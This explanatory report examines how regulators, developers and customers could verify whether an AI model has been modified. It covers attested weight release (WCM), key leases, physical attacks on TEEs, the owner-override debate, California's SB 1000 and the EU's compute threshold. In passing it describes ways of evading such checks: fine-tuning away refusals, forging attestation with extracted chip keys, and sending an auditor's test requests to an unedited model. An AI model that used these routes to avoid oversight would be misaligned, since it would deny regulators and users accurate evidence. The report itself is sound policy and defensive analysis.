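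How much it matters that a service refuses a modified system depends on the user's alternatives. Keverenge (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that people who install GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, lose contactless payments in Google Wallet. Many users in Europe can pay with another app, but North America, home to about 35% of GrapheneOS users, has few substitutes. The GrapheneOS team calls Google's check "phony" because it rejects their system but accepts phones that have gone years without security updates. Keverenge confirms that phones on Android 12 or older can pass the strictest check without recent updates. A phone can therefore pass the check and still be insecure, much as a harmful answer can pass through an approved filter.

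Mozilla's Firefox browser has a milder version. Sneddon (2026) reports in *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* that Mozilla added Google's check for AI features that run on servers, while the browser itself still works on modified phones. In a reply quoted in the forum thread *Mozilla Added Google Play Integrity to Firefox for Android*, Mozilla says it wants to keep bots off its costly servers and always accepts a Mozilla account instead of the check. Owners of modified phones can therefore use these features by signing in.

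An app store, a business customer or a network that the model needs could demand proof that a guardrail ran. In the post *ClawGuard*, Jin argues that online services have a motive to do so, because users blame the service when somebody's badly configured agent causes harm there. He calls ClawGuard a research prototype and names no service that requires such proof. Services would also need a common format for the evidence. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) took over TRACE, an open specification for hardware-signed records of what AI agents run. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations had developed it. According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*, each record ties together the software, the environment it runs in and the policies that apply to it.

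Even a strict requirement for proof covers only output that passes through the party imposing it. A hospital's records system, for example, could reject any machine-drafted letter without a valid proof, but a doctor could generate a letter with an unfiltered model and paste it in as their own work.

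## Releasing model keys only to approved machines

A party can enforce a demand for proof only if it controls something the hospital needs. A developer can use the model itself, by delivering the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that passes a check. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). OPAQUE was founded in 2021 as a spin-off from the University of California, Berkeley, and sells a platform for running AI models confidentially, according to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi's TII* (2026). It therefore has a commercial interest in the standard.

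Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains the demand for the standard. Customers increasingly want to run valuable closed models on infrastructure they control. A contract can forbid them to copy or change the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce that contract once the weights leave its servers. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that confidential computing for AI has so far protected customers, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer".

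### From encrypted weights to a running model

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model had never published the weights, and instead offered to install an encrypted copy on the hospital's server. Siddique describes the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a manifest. This identifies the weights, lists the measurements (hashes) of the serving programs the developer accepts, and states what evidence the hardware must supply. The developer and the custodian, the organisation that runs the key broker, both sign it.
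2. The hospital starts the serving program in a TEE. The program generates a temporary pair of keys and gets a single-use challenge from the broker.
3. The hardware signs the evidence:

   evidence = signed [ challenge, measurement of the program, program's public key ]

If the manifest requires a protected graphics processor, that processor supplies evidence too.
4. The broker checks the signatures, the chip makers' certificates and whether anyone has revoked them. It also checks that the evidence is fresh and that the measurement appears in the manifest.
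5. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the model key with the program's public key and sends it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

Because the evidence includes the public key, a hospital that forwarded acceptable evidence from someone else's machine would receive a model key that only the other machine could decrypt. The broker also has to know in advance which manifest to apply, because the hospital could otherwise write a more lenient one, sign it and present it as the developer's.

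The permission expires unless the program renews it at set intervals. If renewal fails, the program must stop serving the model and erase the key. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends a similar "renewable lease", because a machine's state can change after it receives the key. With a one-day interval, the developer could shut down a misused model within a day, but a two-day network failure would also leave the hospital's doctors without it. A longer interval would make such failures less disruptive but give a misused model more time to run.

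### Which edits the scheme could prevent

The serving program decrypts the weights in memory that the hospital's administrators cannot read. They never get a readable file, so they cannot use their own tools to fine-tune or merge the model. The table shows what should happen if the hospital tries to change it anyway.

| What the hospital does | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Runs the approved program | The broker releases the key |
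| Rewrites the program so that it loads an adapter | The measurement changes and the broker refuses |
| Removes a filter built into the program | The measurement changes and the broker refuses |
| Copies the encrypted files to another computer | The files stay unreadable |
| Uses an adapter function that the approved program already has | The edited model runs, unless the program also checks the adapter |
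| Edits a different model whose weights are public | The edited model runs, since it needs no key |

Anyone who holds readable weights can leave out ordinary guardrails. The filter in the third row improves on them because only the program that contains the filter can read the model.

The fifth row depends on how carefully the developer reviewed the program. Siddique warns that approving a measurement does not make the software safe. If an approved program has a function for exporting the weights, that function still works after attestation. Preventing edits also does not stop prompts from getting around the safeguards of an unchanged model.

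The hospital has good reasons to edit its model, so a developer who blocked every change would lose it as a customer. The developer could instead approve a program that fine-tunes the model inside the TEE and returns the result in encrypted form. The broker could release the key to the edited version only after receiving an attested safety score for those exact weights, of the kind Schnabl and colleagues designed. If the training on discharge letters had weakened the model's refusals, the hospital would find out before any doctor used the edited version. Requiring a score would add to WCM as Siddique describes it, since the release conditions he lists concern software and hardware, not test results.

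None of this can apply to weights that are already public, because people who have downloaded them don't need a key. A criminal who can't get the key to a closed model can therefore switch to an open one.

The hospital's own edited model has the same problem on a smaller scale. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that fine-tunes a base model on its own data may count as the model's owner. The hospital could then use key release to keep its weights secret from a cloud company. But this would give the hospital's regulator no control over the model, because the hospital would still have a readable copy.

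### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The company's own account is the only evidence for either result.

Pogorelec points out that the public demonstration works differently. It runs the broker and the serving program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence instead of a chip's signature and a placeholder instead of a model key. Siddique ran such an example, without a model, for his article. The broker released the placeholder to a program that reported the approved measurement and refused it to one that reported a different measurement.

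OPAQUE also published 91 checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. Siddique says they cover signatures on the manifest, the release of keys, custody while the model runs, and the ancestry of models derived from others. If the levels follow that order, only the last ten checks concern edited models. All 91 pass, but they use synthetic certificates, and none verifies a graphics processor's signature. A pass shows that OPAQUE's code follows the rules OPAQUE wrote for it. Siddique calls this a self-test, not an independent certification, and says that an open format needs implementations by other organisations.

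The hospital's developer would therefore have to repeat the exchange on the hospital's server before trusting that server with valuable weights. The developer would also have to test that the program erases the key when permission lapses, which Siddique says the Python code alone cannot establish.

### Attested deployments at other companies

The Canadian AI company Cohere uses attestation in the opposite direction, with the customer checking Cohere's machine before sending any data. On 16 September 2026, Cohere added an encrypted option to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. The option is meant to keep customers' prompts secret from the cloud provider and from Cohere itself. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the option combines protected Intel or AMD processors with protected Nvidia graphics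 processors and costs nothing extra.

Cohere's documentation page *Remote Attestation* describes a customer-side program that performs this check. For AMD processors, the program examines the evidence itself, following the background-check pattern. For Intel processors, it follows the passport pattern and accepts a signed token, valid for only a few minutes, from Intel's attestation service. At launch, Kerner found it unclear whether verification happened once, when the machine started, or for every request. According to the documentation, the program checks the machine before each session, and every response carries a certificate that the customer can also check.

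A customer still has to know what the approved software does, because anything inside the TEE can read the prompts. Kerner reported that Cohere planned to open its serving software to outside auditors. The documentation describes the code as already open, and built so that outsiders can reproduce the program and compare the measurements. It lists the measured parts as the firmware, kernel, inference software, container policy and graphics drivers, but does not mention the model's weights by name. A hospital that wanted assurance that Cohere had not changed the model would have to ask whether one of those measurements covers the weights.

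Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe in their design paper how a user can check the machine before sending a prompt and how a model owner can check it before releasing a key. The owner could then install a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights. Their key-release procedure closely resembles WCM's, but they leave fine-tuning out of scope and do not report that Anthropic has deployed Claude this way.

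Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns responsibilities for a similar arrangement on machines that the customer or a contractor runs. The customer decides which data may enter the system, but never receives readable weights or the model key. The operator can still switch the machine off or cut its network connection.

| Design | Who has to prove something | Who checks | What the checker then releases |
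| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WCM | The customer's machine | The key broker | The model key |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Cohere's deployment | The customer's program or Intel's service | The customer's prompts |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The machine running the model | The owner's key service, the user, or both | The model key, prompts, or both |
| Nvidia's design | The machine running the model | The key-release authority | The model key |

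These arrangements also pose a risk to the hospital, which would run the developer's software image on patients' letters. Nvidia does not claim to protect against a malicious image from the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party builds the program alone, the others cannot be sure it contains no hidden function for revealing their data. They propose that both sides build it from the same source code and compare the results. The developer would then know that the program keeps the weights secret, and the hospital would know the same about the letters.

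### When the distrusted party owns the machine

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access could obtain attestation keys from current server chips, according to SC Media's *Intel, AMD processor-stored secrets threatened by novel TEE.Fail intrusion*. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its protected virtual machines. Nvidia also lists physical attacks among the things its design does not cover.

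This position is defensible for a company renting a server in a guarded data centre. The customer never enters the building, and the cloud provider would risk its whole business by tampering with the chips. But when the machine receiving the keys is on the customer's premises, the party that the scheme is meant to restrain has physical control of it. OPAQUE tested AMD and Intel servers in clouds, where the customer could not have touched them, so a successful key exchange there provides little evidence about the risk in a hospital's basement.

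As Pogorelec explains, a signature made with a stolen chip key looks the same as one from the genuine chip. The broker therefore could not tell them apart. OPAQUE acknowledges the problem and refers readers to the research. If a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key, and the broker will then reject it. But a customer who had already extracted the weights could keep using the copy without the broker, even after the lease expired.

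How much this matters depends on what the owner stands to gain. A hospital would be taking a large legal risk to obtain a model it can already use for discharge letters. A group that wanted to steal a frontier model or remove its safeguards would have a much stronger motive. For such models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's two highest security levels, which call for a TEE that protects against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say they do not promise this protection for their chips.

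Microsoft advises using physical controls for what measurements cannot detect. The developer could seal the server in a cabinet and have an inspector check the seals, or both sides could agree to use a third party's data centre, though the letters would then leave the building. Seals and occasional inspections might be enough for a regulator that only needs evidence about an ordinary medical model.

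### The owner's right to control the computer

Hardware that restricts its owner was controversial long before anyone used it for AI models. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, argued that "trusted computing" would make computers obey media and computer companies instead of their owners. He also warned that suppliers could wait until users depended on a program and then "change the deal". In the GNU Project's *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, he concluded that a loyal computer must reject remote attestation, so that nobody on the network can find out which software it runs and discriminate on that basis.

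The digital-rights group EFF had narrower objections. In his 2003 essay for the group, Schoen welcomed hardware that stores keys safely and keeps programs apart, and accepted that attestation could help owners discover a virus. But attestation reports an owner's deliberate changes in the same way as an intruder's, and Schoen feared the power this gives outsiders over owners' software. In EFF's announcement of the essay, he praised defences against attackers but objected to "treating computer owners themselves as the bad guys".

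His remedy was "owner override", which would let the owner, but not a virus, tell the computer to report different software from what it was running. An early version appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). Owners could still use attestation to detect tampering, but a website could no longer rely on it to dictate their choice of browser. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, judged that this would prevent most of the loss of control and keep most of the security benefits.

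An unnamed supporter of trusted computing replied in *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) that override would make remote attestation useless. They compared override to fixing the limitations of digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and thought EFF would do better to call for the removal of attestation. They also argued that nobody loses a choice, because users can decline a service if they dislike its conditions, and that some services would not exist without a way to protect the data they send. They blamed lock-in mainly on a separate feature, sealed storage, which lets only a particular program decrypt a file.

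In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) told Intel that the technology could reduce owners' choice and control even if they had to opt in.

### Owner override and edited models

In the case of the hospital's regulator, the supporter is right about override. With override, the hospital could strip every refusal from its model and have the server report the version that passed the safety test. Override would also defeat WCM, because a customer could report the approved serving program, run a different one and still receive the model key. EFF designed override for cases where attestation should serve the owner rather than check what the owner is doing.

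The argument about new services is also fairly convincing. A developer that would never give the hospital readable weights might agree to install encrypted ones, and the letters could then stay in the building. The hospital would get a better model and could still run any other model on its other machines.

Lock-in is harder to dismiss. WCM combines attestation, which EFF criticised, with a key that only approved software can use, which EFF's critic blamed. If the hospital fine-tuned a model inside such a system, the improved weights might remain encrypted under the developer's conditions. The hospital could not move them to another supplier, and the developer could refuse to renew the key or charge more for it. The supporter thought buyers could take lock-in into account beforehand, as travellers accept that they will have to eat at local restaurants. But Apple's adapters stopped working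 with the next operating system, which seems closer to Stallman's warning that the terms may change later.

A developer could also use the conditions in a manifest for purposes other than safety. It could refuse a serving program because it removes the filter, or because it connects to a competitor's records system. In both cases, the broker would reject the program because its measurement isn't on the list. Siddique notes that reviewers can inspect the policy, so they could see which software a developer accepts, but they might have to ask why it rejects the rest. A contract could limit this power by requiring the custodian to renew the key as long as the hospital met agreed safety conditions, but this would work only if the custodian were independent of the developer.

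A regulator could manage with less control by leaving the hospital free to edit an open-weight model and requiring only that the server report the edit truthfully. The hospital could still change its software or refuse attestation, but it could not send false evidence. If the hospital refused, the regulator would know it had no evidence and could decide how to respond. This would not satisfy Stallman, who objects to any outsider learning what a computer runs, and it would not fully answer Schoen's objection if the hospital had no realistic choice but to comply.

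Owners may also want to limit their own power to deceive. *Tied to the mast* (2014), a reply to Stallman, called his rules on remote attestation the weakest part of his definition of a loyal computer. It asked him whether the rules would forbid an owner from ordering the machine to become disloyal. A hospital might willingly give that order, because patients and insurers would have more reason to trust its report about an edited model if its own administrators could not falsify it.

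## What laws ask about modified models

The hospital's regulator can require evidence only if a law lets it. California and the European Union both have rules for people who modify someone else's model. California's rule covers labels hidden in generated images, video and audio, while the EU's depends on how much computing the modification took. An edit can remove all of a model's refusals without breaking California's rule or coming near the EU's threshold.

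### California's hidden labels

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, is meant to help people tell whether AI made a picture, video or recording. Companies must put a "latent disclosure" in the media their systems produce, which is a label that software can read but people don't normally notice. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Eight weeks later the governor signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act and took effect immediately.

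According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the label must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the content. The label must also have a unique identifier and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The duty applies as far as technically feasible.

The original Act covered only providers with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 dropped that limit, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. TechInformed points out that the definition includes systems that write text, but the labelling duties apply only to images, video and audio. So the hospital's discharge letters don't need a label.

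Suppose the hospital also licenses an image generator to illustrate patient leaflets. A technician fine-tunes it on the hospital's own drawings, and the edited version stops adding the label. The table compares what happens under the two versions of the Act.

| | Original Act | After SB 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any edit | The provider's contract must require the hospital to keep the labelling function | The provider must tell the hospital about its duties under the Act |
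| The provider learns of the edit | It must revoke the licence | It must either end the hospital's permission or notify the hospital |
| Time limit for the provider | 96 hours | 72 hours |
| What the hospital must do | Stop using the system once it loses the licence | After a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report which within 96 hours |

If the provider learns of the edit at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. If it sends a notice at the last moment, the hospital has until 9 a.m. the following Monday. So the generator could produce unlabelled pictures for seven days after the discovery, compared with four under the original Act, but the hospital gets a chance to repair it. If the hospital sends no report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must tell California's Attorney General.

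### A duty that begins with knowledge

These deadlines start only when the provider knows about the edit. Under SB 1000, a provider does not have to monitor or investigate what licensees do with its system, and Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists this among the main features of the new procedure. The provider also has to be able to identify the licensee. A developer that releases open weights usually does not know who has downloaded them, so it cannot act against an anonymous editor. Even a known editor can keep the files after losing permission to use them.

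The state legislature's analysis of a June draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), explains that the changes were meant to fit common licensing practices. It also records an objection from the industry group TechNet, which said the draft put "the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers" and wanted licensees to have duties too. The final law gives licensees one duty, which begins only when they receive a notice.

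TechNet has a point, because a developer with a duty to monitor would need some view into every customer's machine, and the hospital wouldn't want an image company looking around a server that also holds patients' letters. But the rule gives providers a reason not to test their customers' systems, since they only have to deal with a violation if they find one, and then they have 72 hours to do it.

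The last step also relies on trust. The hospital has to report that it fixed the generator or stopped using it, but the provider has no duty to check the report. A signed letter would be enough, so this is attestation only in the loose sense of a party vouching for itself.

### Testing for a missing label

Outsiders can do some of the checking that providers may skip. Each provider must offer a free public tool that reads its labels. Users can upload a file or give a link, and other software can call the tool automatically. An investigator could request 20 pictures from a licensee's public image service and submit the unaltered files to the tool. If it found no labels, the service would almost certainly not be adding them. The investigator could then send the results to the provider, which would find it hard to keep claiming it didn't know labels were missing. SB 1000 doesn't define how sure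 a provider must be to "know".

The test works without the weights or the editor's help, because the rule concerns something that should be in every picture. A rule about refusals would be harder to enforce this way, since a model may refuse 99 harmful requests and answer the hundredth.

However, the investigator has to generate the pictures, because an unlabelled one found online proves little. According to the committee's analysis, screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing programs can remove watermarks. Someone can also discredit a genuine photograph by passing it through a generator that adds a label but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The new measures described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) include a ban on deleting digital watermarks, which lets the state punish people who delete them but doesn't make the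 watermarks harder to delete.

Attestation would suit this rule better than it suits most others. If a separate program adds the label after the model makes the picture, the hospital could prove to the provider that this program had run, just as it could for a guardrail. SB 1000 requires only the report from a licensee, not such proof.

### Model hubs from January 2027

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, adds a rule for websites and apps, such as Hugging Face, that let Californians download a generative system's weights or source code, whether or not they charge. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the labels. SB 1000 left this rule in place.

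The hub's obligation again depends on what it knows, but violations would be easier to identify here than under Hugging Face's own ban on models designed to cause harm. Whether a model adds labels doesn't depend on the uploader's purpose. A hub in doubt could run the model and examine the output. It might also learn of a violation from the model's page, if the uploader advertised that the labels were gone.

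It can be hard in practice to decide what counts as the system. If a separate program adds the developer's label, even unmodified weights produce unlabelled pictures when run without it. A hub that offers only the weights might then break the rule with an original model. The Act's definition of a hosting platform mentions "source code or model weights", which suggests that legislators had such downloads in mind, but it doesn't specify what a hub must do about weights that come without the labelling program.

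The Act requires no label on text, so this rule does not affect text models with their refusals removed. An edited image model that produces images the original refused to make also complies, provided it labels them.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For providers, large online platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that ignored the rule for 30 days could owe $150,000. The sentence on daily counting doesn't mention hubs or licensees, so on a literal reading, a hub that left one unlabelled model up for a month might owe only $5,000. That is unlikely to deter a company that Nvidia agreed to buy for almost $13 billion.

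### The EU's one-third test

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "general-purpose" AI model, one that can do many different tasks, must document how it built the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If every edit created a new model, the hospital would have all these duties once it trained the model on its letters.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission presumes such an effect when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

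A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weight. If the developer trained the hospital's 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, that took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The hospital trains on 50,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or 25 million tokens.

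| | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fallback threshold | 690 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 25 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

To reach the one-third threshold, the hospital would have to train on 10 billion letters, 200,000 times as many as it did. With LoRA it would need even more, because each letter takes less computation when the computer doesn't have to work out adjustments for the frozen weights. Quantising or merging models involves little or no training, so those edits would hardly ever reach the threshold.

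Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. For this model, the fallback is about a seventh of the true threshold, but the hospital is still below it by a factor of almost 28,000.

The one-third test applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result always counts as the same model, however much computing it takes. An outsider's duties after crossing the threshold are limited to documenting the modification, including the changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's published answers to common questions. The Commission says the high threshold spares the great majority of developers from an excessive burden.

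### What the amount of computing leaves out

The test is a sensible way to decide who should write documentation. Someone who has done a third as much training as the original developer has in effect built a new model, and nobody else could describe it. But the amount of training is not a reliable measure of whether a model has kept its safeguards, since training far below the threshold can remove most of its refusals.

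The underlying criterion in the guidelines is a significant change to the model, which can include a change in its systemic risk. Someone who strips the safeguards from a very capable model with a few hours of training has arguably changed its systemic risk a great deal, even though they used almost no computing power. A strict regulator could try to treat them as a new provider on that basis.

In its own answers, however, the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. It also says that the guidelines are not binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The argument therefore remains open in principle, but the Commission would have to bring the case and has more or less said it won't.

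If the person who removes a model's safeguards isn't a provider, the original developer may still have some responsibility. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. According to Freshfields, the guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its use unless another party significantly modifies it. On that reading, a lightly edited copy that no longer refuses requests is still the developer's model. The developer can't recall the copy, so the duty could only work in practice before release, when the developer can assess how the model would behave without its safeguards.

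A developer might try to forbid such edits in the licence, but the model could then lose an exemption under the AI Act. The Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from several documentation duties, but under the guidelines a model qualifies only if its licence lets people modify it without restriction. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms against using a model in especially risky areas. A clause against using the model for cyberattacks would probably be compatible with the exemption, but a clause against removing its refusals might not be, because it restricts modification rather than use.

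The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and one of the fallback thresholds depends on this figure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the figure, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

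### How the EU can check

The Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Its AI Office began by sending providers formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

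These powers concern providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission would have little reason to write to the hospital. If the Commission doubted that the hospital was below the threshold, it could count the hospital's graphics processors. One Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so it would need more than seven years to perform 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

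A company with 1,000 such processors could do the same work in about three days at full speed, or perhaps a week in practice. The Commission would then have to rely on the company's records or on better evidence. The guidelines' annex lists two ways to estimate the amount of computing used in training, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture, but a company can misreport the inputs to either.

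Attested fine-tuning records could help establish how much computation a company used to modify a model. If the records form an unbroken chain from the original model's hash to the released model's hash, the company can't leave out a training run. An examiner who also knew the size of each dataset and the number of passes through it could add up the operations. The total is easier to verify from such records than the model's safety, because it depends only on what the company did and not on how the model behaves afterwards.

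The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, which can include medical ones and would matter more to a hospital. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these rules to leave time for the necessary technical standards. It also reports that the EU's own watermarking duties apply from 2 December 2026. As in California, an outsider can check for a missing watermark more easily than for a missing refusal.

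### Detecting an edit without the editor's help

An authority may suspect that someone has edited a model and is hiding the change. What it can find out depends on whether it can use the model and whether it can also obtain the weights.

Suppose a company says its public chatbot runs the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The authority could send the chatbot 50 independent harmful requests of the kind Cao and colleagues used, and become suspicious if it complied with five or more. The original model, which complies with 0.7% of such requests, would fail this test about once in 36,500 tries. An edited model that complied with 34% of them, as one of theirs did, would pass about once in 55,000 tries.

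The calculation assumes that the authority grades answers the way the researchers did and that the company uses the original settings. A changed system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, could also raise the compliance rate even if no one edited the weights. The authority could reduce the risk of mistaking a prompt change for edited weights by running its own copy of the original model with several prompts for comparison.

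A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. Many edits leave refusals intact, and a filter could block harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses. The company could also recognise the authority's requests and send them to an unedited model. The authority can't run the test on the hospital's model, since only hospital staff can use that model.

An authority that has a model's weights can look for signs of where they came from. If the modification is a separate adapter, the original files are unchanged and hashes are enough to identify them. If the model was fully fine-tuned, the authority can compare its weights with the original's, since a short training run usually leaves most of them close to their old values. Models trained separately from different random starting points don't match in this way. Close weights therefore suggest that one model was derived from the other, although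 long training or deliberate disguise could weaken this evidence.

A watermark like AttestLLM's can add to this evidence. That watermark had roughly 640 bits, and the fully fine-tuned copy matched about 109 more of them than a model without the watermark. If each bit matched independently, a gap that large, about nine standard deviations, would almost never occur by chance. But the unmarked model matched 68% of the bits instead of 50%, which suggests that the bits do not behave like independent coin tosses. A court would want to see the result repeated on many models.

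Showing which model a chatbot was derived from is more useful for settling copyright or licensing questions than safety questions. An authority that knows the chatbot comes from Llama still has to test whether it refuses harmful requests. The authority also needs a legal right to the weights, and if whoever modified the model has to hand them over, the check requires some involvement from that person.

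### Auditors

California laws signed in September also set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) identifies the laws as AB 1405 and SB 813 and says that Connecticut and Virginia already had similar frameworks.

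An auditor of this kind could choose the safety test, run it on the exact weights of the hospital's edited model and vouch for the result to a regulator, an insurer or a partner clinic. No one does this now. The auditor's assurance would be more credible than the hospital's own, because the auditor would have other clients and a registration to lose. But if the hospital paid the fee, the auditor would have a reason to please it, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

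At least one of the new laws, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The risk of a lawsuit gives operators a stronger reason to care about the audit results than a small fixed penalty would.

Such an operator may well build its chatbot by fine-tuning an open-weight model and retrain it whenever users lose interest. To tell whether an audit still applies, parents and regulators would need its result to be tied to the weights in use, as Schnabl and colleagues propose.
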